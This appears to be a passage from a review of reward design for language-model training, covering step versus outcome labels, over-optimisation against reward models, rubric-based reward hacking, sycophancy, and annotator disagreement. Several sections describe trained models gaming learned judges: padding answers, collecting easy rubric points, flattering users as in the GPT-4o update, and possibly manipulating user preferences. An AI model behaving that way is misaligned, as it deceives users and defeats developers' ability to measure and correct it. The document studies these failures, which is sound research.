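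Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that replaced the annotators with their large step-trained model. It labelled the same sets of solutions either step by step or as a whole, and small reward models trained on the step labels did better at every dataset size. This is the study's best evidence for narrower labels, because the judge and the solutions were the same for both kinds of label. Step labels have the advantage because they locate the error. Both kinds carry the same information about a correct solution, but for a wrong solution with ten steps, the position of the first mistake can add as much as 3.3 bits. Training on the large model's whole-solution labels also worked better than training on simple answer checks, which give full marks to a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

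The team also tested its large models on recent US science and mathematics exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training:

| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | Outcome-trained model | Step-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competitions) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
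| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

Overall, the step-trained model picked a correct solution to about 21 more questions than the outcome-trained one. On the three AP exams, the outcome-trained model did worse than taking the most common answer. The difference in training data affects these results too.

### Step labels without annotators

Few teams can pay for 800,000 labels, so researchers looked for ways to produce them automatically. In Math-Shepherd, the best-known method, a language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks the final answers. If six of eight continuations are correct, the step scores 0.75. Some versions accept a step if at least one continuation is correct.

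Such a label is easy to verify, but it measures the model's chance of reaching the right answer more than whether the step is correct. A wrong step will look harmless if the model later corrects it, and a sound first step in a very hard problem will score zero if the model never reaches the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. A reward model trained on labels of this kind scored 28.9 out of 100, while one built on the same base model but trained on the labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected from people scored 56.5.

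Other methods avoid the repeated sampling. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on outcomes to estimate, after each step, the chance that the solution will end correctly. It treats a sharp drop in that estimate, such as from 0.8 to 0.2, as a sign of error. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) also gets step scores from a model trained only on whole solutions marked right or wrong.

In January 2025, DeepSeek decided against step rewards for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On mathematics and programming tasks, a program rewarded the model for a correct result and for using the required format. The team had tried process reward models and found them useful for choosing among finished answers, but gave three reasons for not training against them: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, and the model being trained will learn to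 exploit the reward model. R1's success made outcome rewards the standard choice for tasks with checkable answers. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek still trained R1 with reward models based on people's preferences, a kind it later replaced with rubric-guided judging in DeepSeek-V4.

### How much information an outcome carries

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome labels are worse in principle or only in practice. In their setting, a task has H steps, each with its own hidden reward, and the label gives only the total. A developer can fit a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals. Jia and colleagues prove that, for any new policy, the error in the average reward this function predicts is at most a constant times

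$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of labelled attempts, |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the developer considers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, which is how many times more often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation than the policy that produced the data. Training on step rewards also needs data in proportion to C, so outcome labels are no worse except for factors that depend on the number of steps. Because of those factors, a developer needs eight times as much data to keep the bound the same when the number of steps doubles.

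Surprisingly, C concerns single steps. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices. It is then about a million times as likely to make all 20. Earlier analyses suggested that outcome labels would require data in proportion to that million, but Jia and colleagues show that a factor of two can be enough.

The proof assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among those considered, and that a situation includes everything relevant to what happens next. C also stays small only if different routes lead back to the same situations. A robot can return to the same position by many paths, but a language model's situation is all the text it has written so far, so two different texts never lead to the same situation. The theorem is therefore more useful for robotics than for chatbots, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge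 that when each word counts as a step, the advantage over the older analyses essentially disappears.

A similar result holds for comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, but its bound has an extra factor of Ve^{2V}, where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 110,000 when V is 5. When one answer is far better than another, nearly everyone chooses it, so the choices provide little information about how much better it is.

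The guarantee also applies only to the total across steps. Errors on two steps can cancel out, so a fitted function may be good enough for training and still misidentify the step that went wrong. This makes the theorem less useful for finding out why an answer failed than for improving a policy.

Jia and colleagues also show that labels from sampled continuations can mislead when a developer uses them directly as rewards. Suppose a problem has a safe method, which succeeds 90% of the time whatever the model does next, and a clever one, which always succeeds if the next step is right and always fails if it is wrong. The model currently gets that step right half the time. If the reward for each step is the chance of success after it, the rewards add up to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for the safe method and 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 for the clever method done correctly, so training favours the worse method. Rewarding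 the *change* in the chance of success corrects this. If the model initially chooses between the methods at random, its chance of success starts at 0.7, so the changes add up to 0.2 for the safe method and 0.3 for the clever one.

### Step judgments and step rewards in 2026

Recent work has returned to grading steps, often using the final answer as a check. Fan, Cong and colleagues trained a judge that reads a solution, reasons about it, labels every step and then marks the final answer right or wrong. The judge was rewarded only for being right about the final answer, so its step labels were never checked during training. After training on 3,200 solutions, a small Qwen3 model's score on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus, which had no special training for the task, scored about 79, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. A related Qwen3 model reached 77.7 with this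 method, but only 28.6 with AutoPSV's method on the same amount of data.

This is a much stronger form of what Uesato and colleagues noticed in 2022. Fan, Cong and colleagues explain it with an inequality:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is how much information the judge's written reasoning Z gives about the true step labels Y, beyond the judge's first impression R of the solution. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D after that first impression, H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the true step labels are also known. Suppose the outcome is a coin toss given the first impression (one bit of uncertainty), the judge is wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels fully determine the outcome. The reasoning must then contain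 at least 0.53 bits of information about the step labels.

The last term is close to zero in mathematics but not for agents, which can make a mistake and still finish the task. The gains for agents were smaller. On AgentProcessBench, where the judge has to find an agent's first error, the Qwen3 model that gained 25 points in mathematics rose from 43.7% to 49.1%.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, used step scores only where outcome rewards teach nothing. In the usual training method, a policy writes several solutions to a problem and learns from the differences in their rewards. If all of them are wrong, there are no differences. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times out of eight in 66% of groups. VeriGate switches to a process reward model in these cases and otherwise relies on a program that checks the answer. The figures below are averages over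 six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the scores in the paper:

| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Final answer, with step scores when every solution fails | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative improvements. Most of the 12% comes from one 30-question exam on which the larger model went from two correct answers to three. The small model's result on GSM8K is more striking. It scored 31% when trained on step scores alone, compared with 71% when trained on final answers. The general reason, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), is that a process reward model is itself a learned judge, so a policy can learn to get high scores from it without solving the problems.

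That danger is smaller when a program can check the steps as well. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on GSM8K and compared the numbers in its steps with the calculations in a reference solution. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to rewarding plain observations. Accuracy was 63.7% with step rewards and 53.8% with outcome rewards. The untrained model scored 33.1%, but it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The step rewards contained more information than the outcome rewards because they drew on a full worked solution.

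Better accuracy did not bring better reasoning. Palandye and colleagues examined 45 solutions from each model and judged the reasoning valid in about 10 from the model trained on step rewards and 18 from the one trained on outcomes. The paper's abstract has the opposite result. The step-trained model wrote longer solutions, repeated itself and sometimes contradicted itself, but still earned credit for each matching number. Training on a mixture of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward produced valid reasoning in 27 solutions and 61.1% accuracy on the full test.

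Steps are harder to judge when an AI agent analyses data by writing and running code. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found that existing process reward models penalised agents for harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name and learning from the error message. The models also missed code that ran without errors but did the wrong thing, as when an agent reported drawing a 5.5 km buffer zone on a map that did not show one. The team used six of these models to choose among 16 attempts at each task in the DABStep benchmark. The chosen attempts were right 24 to 34% of the time, compared with 38.0% for taking the most common answer.

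Qiu and colleagues built a judge that can run code to inspect the data. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for a mistake the agent can recover from and 0 for one it can't recover from. This judge scored 40.9% on the same test. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that was half the final result and half the average step score. The model reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two other data-analysis tests, and beat versions of the same model trained on outcomes alone or on worked examples. The judge's step labels came from another language model, which matched human experts on 86 of the 100 labels the team checked. Qiu and colleagues overrode the judge on the last step whenever it disagreed with the true result.

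### Where no final answer can be checked

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with a known answer. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that research on process reward models still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic can verify a step. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) separates two situations that the term "process supervision" tends to blur. A supervisor may know the right answer and compare the reasoning with it, or may be able to judge the reasoning only by its own logic and consistency. A doctor reviewing the painkiller answers is partly in each situation, because the leaflet gives the right answer only for the dose limit.

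The finding that a good result can hide bad reasoning should also apply to a chatbot's advice. If the chatbot tells the patient not to double the dose because painkillers stain the teeth, a label that covers only the advice will be positive. Someone has to read the reason to see that it is wrong, and the same reason may lead to bad advice when the next patient asks a different question. Uesato and colleagues expect the problem to be worse outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can itself produce a highly rated outcome. For instance, manipulating users may raise their reported satisfaction.

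Uesato and colleagues recommend process feedback wherever no reliable and complete measure of the outcome exists, partly because rewarding outcomes may encourage a model to manipulate users. For example, an assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction over many conversations may gain by steering the user towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action separately, on its own merits, the assistant gets no extra reward for an action when the user's preferences later change. This argument applies even when there is no checkable answer, though Uesato and colleagues had not tested it. However, raters must understand each action well enough to judge it, and such raters may be hardest to find where outcomes are hardest to measure.

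The value of locating errors probably carries over too, since Lightman and colleagues' small experiment kept the judge fixed and changed only how finely it labelled. But that judge was trained on labels for problems with known answers. Tone has no known answer, and one reviewer may find a sentence cold that another finds admirably direct.

The cheaper methods depend much more on a checkable outcome. Math-Shepherd needs a program that can count successful continuations to label each step. A judge model could count considerate replies instead, but its mistakes would carry over into the step labels. VeriGate needs a way to check that every attempt has failed. The inequality that explains how step judgments can emerge from outcome training guarantees much less when people who agree about every part of an answer still disagree about the whole. If one in ten of them would give the opposite verdict,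 the guarantee in the earlier example falls from 0.53 bits to 0.06.

MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025) grades models' reasoning on questions that have no agreed final answer. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and more than 23,000 criteria written by experts, which cover whether a response identifies the relevant considerations, weighs the trade-offs and gives advice that someone could act on. Models' results on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict their results on MoReBench. This is a reason to doubt that step judgments learned from algebra will transfer to ethics, although MoReBench tests finished models and does not compare ways of training them.

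Some of its criteria are close to observations, such as whether a response mentions a particular person's interests. Others require judgment, such as whether the response weighs a trade-off well. Two responses could meet the same criteria, and so earn the same reward, while recommending opposite actions.

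## Which reward holds up when a model is trained against it?

Comparing a reward model with people's choices shows how well it grades the answers a chatbot already gives. Training the chatbot against the reward model is a harder test, because the chatbot learns to give whatever answers score highest, including rare ones that the reward model overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers to one prompt. Before training, a chatbot gives a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) the remaining 2%. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a superficial score. Suppose the superficial score is 1 for the bad answer, perhaps because it sounds authoritative, and 0 for the other two. The reward is then 0.54 for the good answer, 0.36 for the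 mediocre one and 0.64 for the bad one. When two answers drawn from this chatbot differ, the better one gets the higher reward 92% of the time.

Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty and so harder optimisation:

| Penalty β | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of bad answers |
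|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

Gentle training helps, because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Harder training finds the one answer that the reward gets badly wrong.

A reward model's errors cause this only when they favour answers that training can make more common. A reward model that overrates all answers by the same amount, for example, still ranks them perfectly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, so training against it does no harm.

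### Over-optimising a learned preference

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a language model's true score rises and then falls as it is optimised against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a small model while tracking the large one's "gold" score, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one.

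The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and a and b depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The team chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

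Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy merely worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also show that if a reward model's errors were ordinary random noise, unrelated to quality, the gold score would keep rising, only more slowly than the reward, so such noise can't explain why the gold score fell.

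More labels help surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the policy may move, measured as KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. The formula also suggests how far to train. Ten times as many comparisons justify adding about 2.3 to K, and going further risks over-optimisation. Their judge was again a large model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted finished answers instead of training a policy.

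Training a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula fitted those methods too. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows the decline, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but each round brings a smaller gain.

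### Length and the fixes for it

The best-known error in verdict-trained rewards is a preference for long answers. Developers have been correcting it for years, sometimes too much. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared short and wordy answers to school mathematics questions and found that an older reward model gave wordy answers higher scores, while some of the best current ones gave them lower scores.

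Correcting one problem with a reward can also cause another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a preference-based reward model, with a length penalty subtracted from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, while its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

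Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed data can distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved, even for someone who knows the true reward. ArmoRM, for example, corrects for verbosity using a reference dataset, but a policy in training soon writes answers unlike those in the dataset. The remedy is to train a policy against the corrected reward and then measure several features of its new answers, such as length, confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published fixes, and none came with enough evidence of this kind.

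### Flattery, and the GPT-4o update

If annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model will learn to reward agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. Suppose a user holds a false belief, such as that doubling the painkiller is safe. If p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, then under gentle optimisation that share changes by about

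$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,\bigl(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\bigr)$$

where the bracket is the difference in average reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them. If 20% of answers agree, agreement scores 0.3 higher and β is 0.5, the share rises by about ten points. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief hardly changes, because p(1−p) is close to zero. Under strong optimisation, averages can mislead. A few agreeing answers with extremely high scores may take over even if corrections score higher on average.

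Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and that the direction of the gap predicted whether training made a model more sycophantic. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep agreement from rising. This also corrects for a single bias, so Lamparth and colleagues' warning applies to it.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in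 check. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The warning signs before release were weak. Standard tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

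The case offers evidence both for and against verdicts. Users' verdicts probably pushed the model towards flattery, but the experts' overall impressions, which are also verdicts, gave the only warning that OpenAI mentions. Asking a narrow question, such as whether the model agreed with false statements, might also have revealed the problem, and OpenAI has since added tests for flattery.

### The same curve with a rubric

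Rubric rewards show the same rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini checking the criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The scores they gave rose together until about step 240. GPT-4o-mini's score then climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% and declined. In science, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. A fixed difference in leniency between the judges would not explain the widening gap.

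A rubric reward can fail because the judge model misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues separate these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. One judge model, the training verifier, supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its judgments weren't used in training.

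Every 25 training steps, the team looked at which criteria the policy had just learned to satisfy, according to the training verifier, and calculated the share that the panel rejected:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,N_i\,J_i}{\sum_i w_i\,N_i}$$

Here w_i is the weight of criterion i, N_i is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and J_i is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. The estimate is cautious because all three judges must reject the criterion.

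| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and wrongly credited about 10%. By the end of training, almost two-thirds of the new credits it gave on medical answers were wrong. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers a policy learns to give when trained against it. Policies with two and four times as many parameters showed the same pattern.

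The damage also appeared on HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving. Each combination of verifier and subject had only one training run, so the exact figures may differ in another run.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types. The examples apply each type to the painkiller question:

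| Verifier error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires the dose limit and the gap between doses, but the answer gives only the limit |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Be careful with this medicine" earns credit for naming the liver risk |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | A warning about kidney damage earns credit for naming the liver risk |

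The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same. Some of these errors seem preventable with better-written criteria, since splitting a compound criterion in two would give the verifier less to miss.

### What the rubric leaves out

Part of the problem would have remained even with a perfect verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model's answers from before and after medical training that used the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

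Judges without a rubric preferred the original model in all four runs, but a better verifier reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or headings. Only 8.6% was on criteria that penalise false claims or unwanted content. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

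During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At those weights, the rise added about 13 points to the reward and the fall subtracted 0.2. Even failing every absence criterion would have lowered the reward by only about 4 points.

The imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but not all the ways it could be misleading, padded or subtly false. Some presence criteria are also very easy to meet. Shan and Shao single out criteria that reward telling the user to consult a healthcare provider, which a policy can meet by adding the same sentence to every answer. The painkiller rubric includes such a criterion, worth 0.7.

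The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Answers became longer during training and contained more claims, including more false ones, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubric would prevent this.

### Trading the key decision for easy points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to compensation in the weighted sum, where points for easy criteria can make up for missing hard ones. A criterion earns the same amount however hard it is to meet. Deciding that a patient needs an ambulance takes clinical reasoning that a reminder to drink water doesn't. If the two carry equal weight, the policy can raise its reward more easily by adding reminders.

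The incentive was visible before any training. The team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how many points the reward changed. Paraphrasing an answer changed its reward by about one point, so smaller changes mean little.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
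| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |

As expected from these figures, training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its score on the physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

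The proposed repair, called ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that match the stages of a medical protocol. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the policy meets criterion i with probability p_i, independently of the others, then a small increase in p_i raises the expected reward at the rate

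$$\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where W_k is the total weight of the group and the product covers its other criteria. Take a group of three equally weighted criteria. If the policy meets each of the other two only 20% of the time, improving on the third is worth 12% of what it was worth in a plain sum. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the third is worth 2.4 times as much. A policy therefore gains more by finishing a stage than by collecting fragments.

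ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, about two points more than grouping the original criteria without failure clauses. Limiting the length of answers hardly helped (27.1), even though it made them 42% shorter. Training the model to imitate good answers from the same dataset, with no reward, gave 66.3, so the data did not cause the low scores.

Missing criteria can't fully explain the loss, since grouping the same criteria recovers about a third of it. They may still explain part of it, because the failure clauses add penalties that the original rubric lacked. In a separate set of runs, ProRubric slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Training on the plain sum lowered the score from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, while the model trained with ProRubric scored 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3. ProRubric still adds up credit across groups, and that model's answers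 grew to more than three times their original length.

A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria. The collapse also did not occur in every domain. With a plain sum, scores on comparable held-out criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judge models given no rubric also almost always preferred the trained model's writing.

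### One rubric, five judges

Even with a fixed rubric, the choice of judge model affects how well the trained model performs. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model separately with each of five judges, which read the whole rubric and gave one score. The trained models scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on HealthBench, compared with 25.7% for the untrained model. The 4.3-point difference between the best and worst judges was about as large as the 3.9-point gain from training with the worst one.

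The ranking complicates the advice to use a stronger verifier, because a verifier that checks single criteria accurately may not lead to the best overall score. Training against GPT-4o-mini, Mahmoud and colleagues' weak verifier, gave the top score of 33.9%, while training against GPT-OSS-120B, their strong one, gave 32.2%. GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, which may have raised its score, although a judge from another model family gave similar rankings.

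Long answers were a problem here too. When answers were cut off at 4,000 characters, 97% of those from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached the limit, and the model scored 20.8%, below the untrained model's 26.6%. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, a length penalty cut the average answer length by more than half and raised the score from 29.6% to 31.4%. It is unknown whether the penalty also made the model overconfident, as in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

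Training against the average of two judges worked less well than training against the better judge alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone led to a score of 29.6%, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone to 33.8%, and their average to 30.7%. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most raised the score to 34.7%. The best version, with a different pair of judges, also gave more weight to the more confident judge and reached 36.4%. In science, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

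Discarding disagreements is risky, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If only one judge flags a dangerous dose, the policy learns nothing from that answer.

### Repairing the reward

Supporters of rubrics reply that most of these faults can be fixed, and the experiments partly support this. A better verifier sharply reduced wrongly awarded credit, and failure clauses penalized a needless medical test. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing a rubric's defects before training starts, as a complement to safeguards used during training.

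Another option is to keep changing the criteria the policy has to satisfy. Yang and colleagues drop a random 30 to 50% of them at each step, so that no single trick always works. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 7 points in science and 3 in medicine. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. But dropout barely changed the peak itself, so a developer who knew when to stop training would get most of the benefit without it.

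Updating the rubric during training is more ambitious. Criteria written in advance can miss faults that appear only once the policy has changed, such as a new habit of ending every reply with the same disclaimer. A developer who notices the habit can add a criterion against it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which plants known biases in a judge to study how reward hacking begins, notes that negative criteria and rubrics updated during training can help but do not detect reward hacking, so someone still has to notice the fault.

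The main argument for an overall check alongside the rubric is that it can catch problems the rubric misses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-verifier runs, the rubric scores showed no problem, but a panel of judges who compared whole answers without the rubric found one. Such panels are expensive, so the team also tried a cheaper signal from the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This gap narrows while the policy is learning what the rubric requires. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas the training reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

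This signal can show when to stop, but not whether the rubric is missing something. To check for that, the clinic could ask a few doctors to compare new answers with old ones without seeing the rubric, and stop training when the doctors begin to prefer the old ones. It should keep those comparisons out of the reward, because a policy trained on them could learn to impress the doctors too.

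## Which labels carry over to contested edge cases?

The clinic's doctors may disagree about which answers are better. One may prefer the new ones because they mention more risks, while another may think a frightened patient should get only two sentences. Reward models often get little training on contested cases like this because developers remove them from the data. The HelpSteer2-Preference team, for example, discarded pairs on which its annotators disagreed too much.

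What a label records about a contested case depends on what people disagree about. Suppose a forum bans posts that reveal where a private person lives, and two moderators reach different decisions:

| In dispute | Example | What a verdict records | What observations record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Does the photograph in the post show the person's house? | Remove or keep, with no sign that the dispute is about the house | The disagreement about the house, which someone can settle by checking |
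| The boundary of a term | The post names the street but not the number. Does that "reveal where someone lives"? | How each moderator reads the phrase, at least for this post | The street and the missing number, if the form asks about them |
| The weight of competing values | The post gives the address of a landlord accused of fraud. Does warning tenants outweigh the landlord's privacy? | Which consideration each moderator puts first | The facts that both moderators accept, but not how to weigh them |

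Observations are most useful in factual disputes. When people disagree about what a term means, a form can replace the term with narrower questions, but somebody still has to decide which answers count as a violation. When they disagree about values, a verdict contains information that observations lack, but that information is mixed with the moderator's beliefs about the facts and the wording. We therefore expect the two kinds of label to differ most on contested cases, as they did on the contentious meals in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment.

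### How often people disagree, and about what

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments behind two preference datasets previously public only in merged form. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of chatbot answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer for helpfulness. Not counting pairs on which everyone's preference was slight, people disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

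The team then read samples of these pairs to find out why. A pair could have several causes, and these were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
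| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Only the errors clearly involve disputes about facts. Ambiguous requests lead to disputes about meaning, and most of the rest are about values or taste. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer has 356 words while the other has 53. Observations such as these word counts would be reliable because nobody would dispute them, but they wouldn't settle which answer is better.

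A standard reward model handles such pairs badly because it gives each answer a single score. The best-fitting difference between two scores is zero both when everyone finds the answers equally good and when half the annotators strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small differences in reward identified the pairs that divided people. The AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, even when they trained on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's.

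Their remedy still trains the model on verdicts, but has it predict both an average reward and a spread. This model identified divisive pairs with an AUC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and was no worse at predicting which answer people preferred. A developer can therefore find out that a case is contested without collecting any observations, but will not learn why.

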